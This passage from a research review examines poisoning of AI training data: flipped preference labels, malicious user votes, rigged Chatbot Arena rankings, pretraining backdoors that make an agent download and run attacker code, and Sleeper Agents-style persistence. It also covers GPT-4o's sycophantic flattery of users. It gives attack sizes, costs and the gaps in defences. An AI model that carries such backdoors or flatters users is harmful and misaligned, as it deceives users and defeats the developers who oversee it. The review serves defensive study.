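Separate suppliers don't help if one attacker gets into both. They also help less with DPO, where malicious comparisons were enough by themselves.

Another option is to have three people rank each pair and take the majority. If honest annotators always agreed and the developer assigned work at random, an attacker who controlled a share s of annotators would win a majority on

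3s² − 2s³

of the pairs. With 50 malicious annotators out of 1,000, that is only 0.7% instead of 5%. To corrupt 0.5% of the data, the attacker would need 41 people rather than five, and to corrupt 5%, 135 rather than 50. The developer would have to pay for three times as many judgments.

Honest annotators often disagree, which gives a single attacker more influence. Suppose each honest annotator picks the safer answer 75% of the time. A majority vote among three of them is wrong on 16% of pairs. If one of the three is malicious and always picks the less safe answer, the majority is wrong on 44%. Majority voting therefore protects clear-cut pairs better than pairs on which reasonable people differ.

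### Weighting annotators by reliability

A developer that has several judgments per pair can also estimate each annotator's reliability and give less weight to those who often disagree with the rest. This works well against someone who mislabels everything. If honest annotators match the majority 75% of the time, that annotator would match it only about 25% of the time. When each annotator judges 43 comparisons, chance moves an honest annotator's rate by about seven percentage points, so a drop of 50 points is easy to detect.

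Someone who mislabels one comparison in ten would have a match rate of about 70%. That is well within the normal range, so the developer could not penalise it without penalising many honest people. Reliability weights therefore don't stop a patient attacker, but they raise the number of annotators needed roughly tenfold. They work better when the same annotators stay for a long time. After 4,300 comparisons, chance would shift an annotator's match rate by less than one percentage point, so a five-point drop would stand out.

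### Filtering and robust training

Filters that look for unusual examples have done poorly. Wang and colleagues removed the 5% of comparisons with the highest loss. The share of longer answers fell from 73.1% to 65.3%, but harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%, probably because the filter also discarded useful safety examples. Pathmanathan and colleagues tried three methods that work on images, based on the model's internal representations, its gradients and its loss, but none separated the malicious comparisons from the honest ones. Removing examples with unusually low loss caught about 60% of the selected poison but missed most of the random poison.

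Training methods designed for careless annotators don't necessarily stop malicious ones. Fu and colleagues compared five ways of learning from preferences on a Llama-2 model. One, rDPO, accounts for random labeling errors, but it reduced the average effect of the attack only from 30.0 points to 28.6. Another, IPO, is less prone to overfitting and reduced the effect to 22.7, but the model trained with it also changed more when the trigger was absent.

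In October 2026, Yang, Xu and Lai proposed what they believe is the first version of DPO built to withstand deliberately flipped labels (*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*). In their simplified models, flipping a label changes the gradient by an amount that depends on how much the two answers differ. The developer can calculate this amount without knowing whether anyone has flipped the label. The method assumes that the attacker has flipped at most K labels and discards the K comparisons whose flips would do the most damage. A milder version keeps those comparisons but gives them less weight.

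Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and the attacker can flip 500. A flip has an impact of 0.2 for the 500 most sensitive comparisons and 0.02 for the rest. In ordinary DPO, the attacker can shift the average gradient by up to 500 × 0.2 / 10,000 = 0.010. If trimming removes the 500 most sensitive comparisons, the attacker can shift it by only 500 × 0.02 / 9,500 = 0.001. But discarding 500 mostly honest comparisons also causes an error, which can be up to 0.011 under the paper's general formula. The guaranteed limit on the total error is then 0.012, slightly worse than with no defence.

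This holds beyond the example because the general error bound for the trimmed method includes the whole worst case for ordinary DPO as one of its terms, so it is never lower than the bound for ordinary DPO. The trimmed method's actual error may be much smaller if the discarded comparisons resemble the ones that remain. Yang and colleagues say that their bounds don't rank the methods, and in their experiments trimming helped most when the attacker had targeted the most sensitive comparisons. The theory doesn't cover an attacker who writes new prompts, and the tests on models outside the simplified class were small and preliminary.

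### Rules that make lying pointless

Some annotators may misreport their preferences because they want the model to share their tastes. Wang and colleagues connect this to the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, which states that if there are at least three possible outcomes and no single voter always decides the result, any voting rule sometimes gives someone a reason to vote dishonestly.

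Strategy-proof methods avoid this problem by restricting the kind of question annotators are asked. Suppose five annotators rate how cautious a model should be, and their honest views are 4, 5, 5, 6 and 8. The average is 5.6. If the last annotator reports 10 instead of 8, the average rises to 6.0, which is closer to what that person wants. The median is 5 either way, so the annotator gains nothing by exaggerating. This holds whenever each person has one ideal point on a single scale and likes outcomes less the further they are from it.

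A saboteur who sincerely wants the model to be harmful can report that preference truthfully, and a strategy-proof rule will count it like any other. The median still limits a minority's influence, as it does in robust averaging, but only if honest annotators have rated the same thing, and they have not rated prompts that contain a secret trigger.

### Looking for the trigger

A developer can search its own preference data for signs of a trigger. In Rando and Tramèr's smallest attack, the same unusual word appeared in 212 prompts, always with reversed labels. A reward model trained on comparisons from trusted annotators would normally match about 73% of the labels, or 155 of the 212. With the labels reversed, it would match only about 57. The difference is 15 times what chance would typically produce, so the word would stand out even if the developer checked every word in the data set. This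 calculation assumes that honest annotators don't use the trigger. If it were a common phrase, the honest labels would hide much of the signal but also weaken the backdoor.

Testing the finished model is harder because the tester doesn't know the trigger, though a similar input may be enough. Fu and colleagues trained models to be unhelpful when the prompt stated that the year was 2024 or 2025, and to behave normally for 2022 and 2023. The models were also unhelpful for 2026 and 2027, which were not in the training data. A developer who varied dates, version numbers and similar details in its tests might find a backdoor of this kind. If the trigger is an arbitrary word, there is no such pattern to follow. Rando and Tramèr have released their poisoned models so that other researchers can practise finding the triggers.

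## Votes and ratings from the public

Some developers train chatbots on users' ratings of their answers, usually a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An attacker needs only an account to submit these ratings, but would have to be hired to mislabel data as a paid annotator. In one experiment, a few hundred malicious votes made a small model more likely to choose false statements and write insecure code. In April 2025, votes from ordinary users apparently helped make a new version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

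### How a vote becomes a training signal

An annotator usually compares two answers to the same prompt, but a thumbs-up applies to a single answer. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) is a training method that can use such votes directly. Averaged over all rated answers, it reduces

loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (s − z)),

where f is +1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down. As in DPO, s is the logarithm of the answer's new probability divided by its old one, and β is a multiplier. The term z measures how far the new model has moved from the starting model overall.

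Before training, s and z are both zero, so every vote has a loss of 0.5. Suppose β is 1 and training doubles the probability of one answer while z stays close to zero. The loss on that answer falls to 0.33 if the user liked it and rises to 0.67 if they disliked it. Training therefore makes liked answers more probable and disliked ones less probable. Developers can also turn votes into a score and add it to the other rewards used in reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT.

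Public votes lack some of the protections that a developer can build into paid annotation. A developer decides which answers its annotators see and can have three people compare the same pair. Users choose what to vote on, and normally only one person sees each answer, so there is no majority to outvote a malicious user. Users also write the prompts, which lets them steer the model towards answers they want to reward. Accounts can also be very cheap: *SecuritySnack*, a survey of account sellers by the security firm DomainTools, lists a shop that advertised Gmail accounts from about $1.37.

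### Voting for false statements

Unlike the attackers in most studies of false preference labels, a malicious voter can vote only on answers the model writes, and the model rarely volunteers the falsehood the attacker wants to reward. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by giving the model a true statement and a false one and asking it to pick one at random. The simulated attacker then voted for the false statement and against the true one. Of the two seven-billion-parameter models they tested, Qwen 2.5 produced the false statement 47% of the time and Zephyr 68%. GPT-5, which they used only to check that the request worked on a stronger model, did so 43% of the time.

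In the main experiments, the researchers trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, of which 200 were malicious. The other 1,800 came from a public collection of rated answers and stood in for honest votes. The researchers then tested the model with new prompts that did not ask for a random choice. Some prompts offered a true or safe option and a false or unsafe one, while others were open-ended, like most questions from real users.

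| What the votes favoured | Bad option chosen when there were two | Effect on open questions |
|---|---|---|
| The claim that an invented animal exists | 51% or 65%, depending on the attacker's prompts, up from 5% | Model kept to its original answers |
| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Model kept to its original answers |
| Insecure code | 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

The model's score on a short general knowledge test hardly changed, so that test would not have exposed the attack.

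The results for open questions are much less alarming than the paper's claim that a single user can change what a model tells everyone. Open questions matter because people who want to know about an animal ask what it is, rather than asking the model to choose between two descriptions. Even when 2,000 of 5,000 votes were malicious, the model answered open questions about the animal and the news as it had before. It gave false answers 16% of the time in a preliminary test where 5,000 of 10,000 votes were malicious, a share that an ordinary user is unlikely to cast.

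The coding result is more worrying. The insecure programs switched off a check that confirms a website's identity, which could let someone intercept private data. Hillel and colleagues suggest that this behavior was easier to plant because the model already knew both ways of writing the code, so the votes only had to change which one it preferred. But when the coding test offered two options, the model chose the insecure one only 53% of the time, which is barely above chance and doesn't support the paper's statement that the model systematically preferred insecure code.

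Honest votes did little to dilute the attack. With 100 malicious votes and 10,000 honest ones, the model still chose the false financial news 73% of the time when given two options. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of malicious votes matters more than their share, because honest votes on other subjects don't push the model back towards the truth. This fits other cases where no honest contributor had data on the behaviour under attack. But the dilution test covered only one subject, and the model had chosen the false news 34% of the time before any attack.

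The attack was also considerably weaker with DPO. The model shifted towards false statements by 11% when it had two options, and false statements appeared in 5% of its open answers. Hillel and colleagues call these effects comparable to those of KTO, which overstates the similarity.

The researchers did not test the attack against a developer who screens votes. A simple filter could find one account that cast 200 votes on nearly identical prompts. If the developer counted at most ten votes per account, the attacker would need 20 accounts, which would cost about $27 at the price DomainTools found. The prompts would still look odd to anyone who read them.

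### A flattering model with no attacker

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 April 2025. The new version praised users too readily, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. After monitoring it over the weekend, the company changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

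OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation of the sycophantic update, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, along with changes to the model's memory of past conversations and more recent training data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward that had been keeping flattery in check. The company added that users' votes sometimes favour agreeable answers.

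For example, suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a candid answer on the main reward but three points higher on user votes. If votes have a weight of 0.2, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall. Raising the weight to 0.5 puts it 0.5 points ahead, so training begins to favour flattery even though users' votes have not changed.

The update got through testing partly because OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't include a test for flattery. The model did well on the standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway because the users in the trial liked it. Such trials count thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, among other measures. A model trained to win votes tends to do well in a test that counts them, so this part of the trial was a poor check on the new reward.

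OpenAI promised to add tests for flattery and to consider blocking a release over problems with personality, honesty or reliability, even when the metrics looked good. It also planned to give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some volunteers try certain models early, and describe known limitations when announcing updates. In its first explanation, the company said it was changing how it used feedback so that users' long-term satisfaction counted for much more.

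The incident suggests that votes can help change the behaviour of a widely used commercial model, which the experiment on Zephyr could not show. It is little guide to how many malicious votes an attacker would need, because the bias seems to have come from a preference shared by many honest users, whereas a malicious minority would usually have to outweigh the honest votes on its chosen subject. OpenAI also changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so the effect of the votes alone is unknown.

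Flattery was easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations. An attacker who used votes to favour insecure code or a false claim about an obscure company would change far fewer answers. OpenAI's new tests for flattery would not detect either problem, though coding security tests might detect the insecure code.

### How well projects vet their contributors

OpenAssistant was a volunteer project to create open training data for chatbots. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 people helped produce 161,443 messages in 35 languages. They wrote prompts and answers, rated each other's messages and ranked competing answers. When several users flagged a message as spam, the system removed it. Moderators reviewed reports of other problems and used a "Trollboard", which listed the users with the most complaints and down-votes,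 so that a few moderators could focus on the most likely troublemakers.

The project had deleted 3,422 (4.6%) of a sample of 74,781 messages. An automated detector gave the deleted messages an average score of 1.39% for sexually explicit content, compared with 0.18% for those that remained, with similar gaps for insults and other offensive content. This is good evidence that the moderation removed offensive messages, but not that it caught deliberate poisoning, because a polite answer containing a subtle falsehood would score low on all these measures. Kilcher and colleagues also found that a small number of very active users had supplied a significant part of the data, so one malicious person among them could have had far more than a 1-in-13,500 share of the influence.

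Paid workers are not necessarily better vetted. Inc. magazine obtained internal documents about the data company Scale AI's work for Google between March 2023 and April 2024. According to Landymore's summary, *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, contractors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and text written by ChatGPT. Former workers said that many were paid anyway and that some returned after being caught. Scale AI disputed the story and said its safeguards removed spam before anything reached customers. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* reports that Business Insider later found company spreadsheets labelling some contractors as "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

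This type of fraud has continued. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors who were supposed to give human feedback on OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI to do it. An internal document told reviewers to judge the overall pattern of a person's work and not to rely on AI detection software, which it called unreliable. Mercor, which hires such contractors, said it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

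A black market in contractors' accounts makes it harder for developers to know who is doing the work. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* found people on Facebook and WhatsApp trading verified accounts on Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI. Workers in poorer countries wanted accounts registered in richer ones because the pay was higher. The reporters paid $100 for an account but never received it. Several people in Kenya offered to work on a reporter's account for a share of the pay, and one showed images of work he said he had done on an Italian account. Another said the platform had blocked 40 of his accounts, so its checks evidently catch some traded accounts. Outlier said it verifies every contributor's identity and investigates suspicious accounts.

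Nearly all these people wanted money, not influence over a model. But checks that fail to exclude someone who submits gibberish are even less likely to exclude a saboteur who does good work on most tasks.

One contractor, who had worked on models for various companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose the worst answer on purpose and at other times chose at random. The account is unconfirmed, but it describes the deliberate mislabelling that experiments on preference data have to simulate. The contractor doubted that it made much difference because hundreds of other people were also rating answers. Pathmanathan and colleagues' results support that doubt, since an attacker without a trigger had to mislabel about a quarter of the comparisons.

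Paid reviewers could still make public feedback safer, because the person who writes the prompt would not be the one who judges the answer. Cox (2026) reports in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that people read real ChatGPT conversations to help improve OpenAI's models, and in a later article that hundreds of contractors rate the answers. A reviewer would probably notice a prompt that asked the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and would have no reason to reward the false one.

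### Rigged rankings of chatbots

Researchers have measured more precisely how many false votes it takes to distort a public ranking. On Chatbot Arena, a user enters a prompt, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site rates models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the gap between two ratings into the probability that one model beats the other. A reward model does the same with the scores of two answers. Rigging the Arena changes a model's reputation without changing its parameters, but false votes in a reward model's training data would distort its scores in a similar way.

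The site hides the models' names until after the vote, but their writing styles can reveal which models they are. Researchers at Google and several universities could identify a chosen model more than 95% of the time from the words in its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), they simulated an attacker who votes only when the chosen model seems to be one of the two being compared.

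| Change in the simulated ranking | Votes needed | Prompts entered |
|---|---|---|
| Second place to first | 696 | 45,000 |
| Fifth place to first | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th place to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The model in second place already had about 20,000 votes, so the attacker needed only about 3% more votes to move it to the top. Most of the attacker's prompts produced no vote because the chosen model rarely appeared.

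*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) describes a more efficient method, which also uses votes between two other models. These votes can help the chosen model because the formula links all the ratings. The researchers report that hundreds of rigged votes can improve a model's rank. In a larger test under ideal conditions, adding 20,000 rigged votes to a record of about 1.7 million votes raised models by about ten places. Even 100,000 votes from other users reduced that gain by only about one place.

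False votes can easily change a ranking when neighbouring models are almost tied. If one model has beaten another 1,010 times and lost 990 times, an attacker needs 21 false votes to reverse the result, compared with 1,001 if it has won 1,500 times and lost 500. False votes used in training probably work similarly, with the most influence where honest users are divided or have not voted.

Chatbot Arena already had software to detect bots, limits on how often people could vote and a rule that discarded votes when an answer revealed the model's name. After the Google-led group warned the site's operators in August 2024, they worked with the group on further defences, including logins and tests to check that voters are human. The operators said they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking.

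The researchers estimated that an attack would cost $440 with no defences in place, mainly for software to recognise the chosen model. Requiring a login might not add much to that cost. If each account could enter 100 prompts, an attacker would need 450 accounts to enter 45,000 prompts, and those accounts would cost about $620 at the price DomainTools found. Logins work better when the site also looks for suspicious voting patterns, because the attacker then has to spread the votes over more accounts.

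Min and colleagues tested several such checks. Suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but attackers who varied their votes avoided suspension. They also tried discarding any vote against a model that had more than a 70% chance of winning according to the existing ratings. This cut the gain from their own attacks from nine or ten places to six or seven, but such a filter also discards honest votes when a weaker model gives the better answer.

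## Poisoned text: whether the attacker's share or the number of documents matters

In the voting experiment on the Zephyr model, 10,000 honest votes did little to weaken the effect of 100 malicious ones. Whether honest data dilutes an attack matters more for web text, where an attacker's pages are mixed with trillions of tokens that other people wrote. Poisoning gets harder as data sets grow if the attacker needs a fixed percentage of the text, but more honest text gives no protection if a fixed number of documents is enough.

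In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents could plant a simple backdoor in models of very different sizes. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Xinyan Hu, Pingbang Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 documents to plant a much more dangerous backdoor.

### 250 documents at every size

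Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. Each model got about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for getting the most from a fixed amount of computing power. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the text. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

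The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger and behave normally otherwise. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's writing by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained about 420,000 tokens. The table shows what share of the training text they make up. It also shows how many documents of this length an attacker would need to control 0.1% of that text, a share assumed in earlier work.

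| Parameters | Training text | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion tokens | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

Although the attacker's share fell by a factor of almost 22, the attack worked about equally well. Clean text probably didn't dilute the attack because, as in the pipeline experiment, the clean text never contained the trigger. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

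### Language switching and harmful requests

Souly and colleagues also tested a trigger that made a model switch from English to German. They took Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, halfway through its pre-training and continued training it on various mixtures of clean and poisoned text. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on, and hardly on their share of the data.

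They couldn't study harmful requests this way. A model without safety training tends to comply with such requests anyway, so a backdoor that removes refusals has no visible effect until the model has been trained to refuse. They tested this kind of backdoor in fine-tuning instead, teaching Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service.

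For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they fitted the formula

success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^k),

where n is the total number of examples and k the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a hundredfold increase in n raises the k needed for an 80% success rate by only about a sixth. The researchers warn that other formulas fit the data too.

In the test with harmful requests, the researchers always included as many clean refusals as poisoned examples and increased only the number of harmless examples on unrelated subjects. A larger pool of honest contributors would presumably also write more refusals, and the experiment doesn't show whether the extra refusals would weaken the backdoor.

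The evidence that attacks need a near-constant number of poisoned samples therefore covers gibberish and language switching in pre-training, and language switching and harmful compliance in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues wrote that backdoors in agents still needed testing.

### When a larger honest pool helps

The absolute amount of poison can matter even when the attack uses no trigger. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained small models on web text that included short passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then measured how often a model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the attacker's company than to the same statement with the names swapped. They set the amount of poison as a share of the text, but the results track the number of poisoned tokens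 more closely than the share.

| Parameters | Malicious share of tokens | Poisoned tokens (approximate) | Increase over a clean model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 280,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 0.1% | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 0.01% | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

A tenfold difference in the attacker's share hardly mattered when the number of poisoned tokens was about the same. Ordinary web pages may seldom compare these companies directly, in which case there was little honest text to counteract the poisoned text.

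In another experiment, the share did matter. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, had a model with a strong liking for some target, such as Catholicism, write short answers to general questions. They removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. These models still started naming the target as their favourite. A data set with 2,000 poisoned answers out of 5,000 was as effective as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, so the attacker had to double the poison when the clean data doubled. The liking probably spread through the style of the answers, in which case every clean answer would counteract it.

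Dilution also helps when poison simply makes a model worse. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share ε of the pre-training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They found that

relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × ε^a,

where C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. They proved that a should generally be 2 if the training objective varies smoothly with ε and the clean model has reached its optimum. Ten times as much clean text would then cut the damage a hundredfold. The exponents they measured were not whole numbers. To explain this, they analysed a simpler model in which rare, extreme examples carry much of the information. In one version of it, a is 0.6 or 1.33, depending on how plentiful the data are relative to the parameters, and a tenfold dilution cuts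 the damage by a factor of only 4 or 22.

Honest contributors therefore dilute an attack to the extent that their material is relevant to the behaviour the attacker wants to change. Many other results, including the 5% figure for poisoned preference data, were each measured at a single data set size, so they can't show whether the attacker's share or the number of poisoned examples matters.

### A backdoor in a command-line agent

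Hu and colleagues trained models with the Qwen3 architecture and 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1% of it poisoned. They then trained each model further to make it an agent that writes shell commands. The added training used no poisoned data and consisted of supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimisation on safety data, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

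The backdoor made the agent write a command to download and run a program from the attacker's website. The attacker could change that program at any time, so the same command could do many kinds of harm. One version of the trigger was ordinary text that could appear in a user's own request. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place where the agent would read it, such as on a web page.

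The researchers gave each finished agent about 1,000 requests containing the trigger and sampled 32 answers to each. Their main measure counts a request as a success for the attacker if at least one of the 32 answers contains the malicious command. The table also gives the percentage of all answers that contained it. The figures are averages over three training runs.

| Parameters | Ordinary trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Ordinary trigger, single answers | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 | Rare trigger, single answers |
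|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues justify the 32-sample measure by pointing out that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. The single-answer rate is more relevant to someone whose agent encounters the trigger once, and at 50.9% it is still alarming.

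With the rare trigger, the backdoor was much less dependable. If every request had a 1.8% chance of producing the command on each try, about 44% of requests would produce it at least once in 32 tries. Only 10.5% did, so a small number of requests must account for most of the successes.

The backdoor almost never activated without its rare trigger. The finished agents never wrote the command in an ordinary command-line test, and they wrote it in at most 0.06% of answers when the researchers removed the trigger from the requests used to test the backdoor. Models trained without poison never wrote it. The poisoned models performed about as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

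Attack success rose with model size but varied between runs, ranging from 24.4% to 83.5% across three runs of the 1.7-billion-parameter model with the ordinary trigger. The style of the poisoned documents mattered even more than model size. Documents in another style, with the same share of the text and the same trigger, reached only 3.2% success on the largest model.

### Why 250 documents and 0.1% are different claims

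Comparing the three model sizes doesn't show whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters, because all three models trained on the same amount of poison in the same amount of text. At a 0.1% share, the poison came to about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts. In five runs with 250 poisoned documents, covering all three sizes, the finished agents never wrote the malicious command. But the documents averaged only about 200 tokens, so each run contained about 50,000 poisoned tokens, an eighth of what Souly and colleagues had used. The runs with 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, are a fairer comparison. In four such runs, at most 1.4% of requests produced at least one hit in 32 attempts.

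Post-training doesn't fully explain the gap. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2024) had already shown that a backdoor making a model output gibberish could survive supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation when 0.001% of 100 billion tokens was poisoned. That is about a million tokens, close to the 420,000 that worked for Souly and colleagues. A backdoor that makes the model output an exact command in response to varied requests seems harder to plant than one that produces gibberish.

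There is also no good evidence that the agent backdoor needs a constant number of documents, even a larger one. With the rare trigger and about 50,000 documents, each model size had only one run on an amount of text suited to that size.

| Parameters | Training text | Malicious share of tokens | At least one hit in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 15 billion tokens | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion tokens | 0.025% | 20.8% |
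| 4 billion | 100 billion tokens | 0.01% | 0.8% |

Neither the count nor the share explains these results. Each figure comes from a single run, and the three-run averages had already varied widely, so chance may account for much of the difference.

An attacker who needs 250 documents has the same amount of work whether the developer trains on 100 billion tokens or 10 trillion. But if the attack requires 0.1% of the training data, the attacker has to supply 100 million tokens for the smaller dataset and 10 billion for the larger one.

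### Whether clean training removes a backdoor

The best-known evidence that backdoors can survive safety training is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). They fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family with backdoors that made it, for example, add vulnerabilities to code. As Souly and colleagues describe it, the backdoors persisted through standard safety training, especially in larger models and in models that reasoned in hidden text before answering. Training on prompts meant to provoke the bad behaviour may even have taught the model to recognise its trigger better. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pre-training, using large amounts of malicious data, and Zhang and colleagues question whether a real attacker would have that kind of access.

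Zhang and colleagues therefore put the poison in the pre-training text, at 0.1% of the tokens, and trained models with 0.6 to 7 billion parameters. Three of the four attacks persisted through later training: producing gibberish on a trigger, repeating a private prompt on a trigger, and a general bias towards certain products or false facts. The fourth, a trigger that made the model comply with harmful requests, did not persist. Ordinary safety training mostly teaches a model to handle harmful requests and has little to do with gibberish or repeated prompts. This suggests that clean training removes a backdoor more easily when it deals directly with the behaviour the backdoor produces.

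Souly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. When they continued pre-training a poisoned Pythia model on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, or about 1.7 million passages, the language-switching backdoor faded only slowly. But when they fine-tuned poisoned Pythia models on 2,000 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate fell almost to zero. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%. The examples did not contain the trigger, but they taught the model not to answer in German. Fine-tuning also removed the harmful-request backdoor from Llama when all the poison came at the beginning, but this took about 100,000 harmless examples.

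Souly and colleagues say they did not show a backdoor surviving realistic safety training, but Hu and colleagues cite their study as evidence of survival. The agent experiment is better evidence of this. At 4 billion parameters with the ordinary trigger, 30.2% of requests produced a hit in 32 tries after pre-training, 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues explain that the base model had not yet learned the format in which an agent receives requests. Clean training taught it that format, which made the backdoor usable, so testing only the base model would have badly underestimated the danger.

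The safety data in that experiment covered harmful conversations, not downloading programs, so it provided little training against the malicious command. Training agents to refuse to run unknown programs might work better, but Hu and colleagues did not test this.

Graf and colleagues found the opposite effect of size. After clean fine-tuning, their smallest model kept about 40% of the planted preference for one company, while the two largest, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, kept less than 15%. The two studies used different planted behaviours, fine-tuning data and amounts of text per parameter, and all their models are small. Their results are not a reliable basis for predicting how much of a planted behaviour would persist in a much larger model.

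Backdoors planted in fine-tuning can also survive further training on clean data. Boisvert and colleagues fine-tuned agents on heavily poisoned data, then trained them further on thousands of clean examples. The backdoor still worked more than 90% of the time in the customer service test and 100% of the time in the browsing test.

A more deliberate method, tested in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026), had better results. A defender who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger plants a second one with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping to remove the original backdoor too. In 115 experiments on an agent with 8 billion parameters, planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. After the training to ignore the known trigger, the original's success rate was below 5% in 35 of 40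 tests. When the attacker had planted two to four backdoors together, planting the defender's backdoor erased only about 36% of them. The attacker's backdoors were all planted by fine-tuning, so it is uncertain how well the method would work on one planted during pre-training.

### How much filtering helps

Poisoned text also has to reach the training data. Graf and colleagues estimated how often a comment posted on a public web page would do so, using simulated comments on archived pages and the filters of an open data set. They detected comments on 3.4% of pages. Of the comments they inserted there, 71.9% survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three gives

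0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013,

or 0.13% of attempts. An attacker who wanted 250 comments in the final data would have to try about 190,000 pages, which Graf and colleagues consider feasible with automated posting.

That probably makes the attack look too easy. The comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, while the documents that worked for Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens. If the number of tokens matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker would need about 8,400 comments in the final data and would have to try more than six million pages. Some sites would also block the attempts, and Graf and colleagues posted only to their own test sites.

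The filters made the attacker's work about 18 times harder because they assessed whole pages and removed most of those with comments, whether or not the comments were poisoned. Only 7.2% of pages with ordinary comments passed, slightly more than the share of pages with poisoned comments. Removing duplicate documents had no effect, presumably because the comments were on different pages.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text in better prose. In Graf and colleagues' test, this left the gibberish in only 1.2% of documents and removed the trigger from most passages meant to plant a harmful-request backdoor. However, 65.3% of the claims favouring one company survived. Rewriting might therefore have stopped the gibberish attack that needed only 250 documents, but it is much less useful against false or slanted claims in normal prose. The most effective documents in the agent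 study also read like ordinary text.

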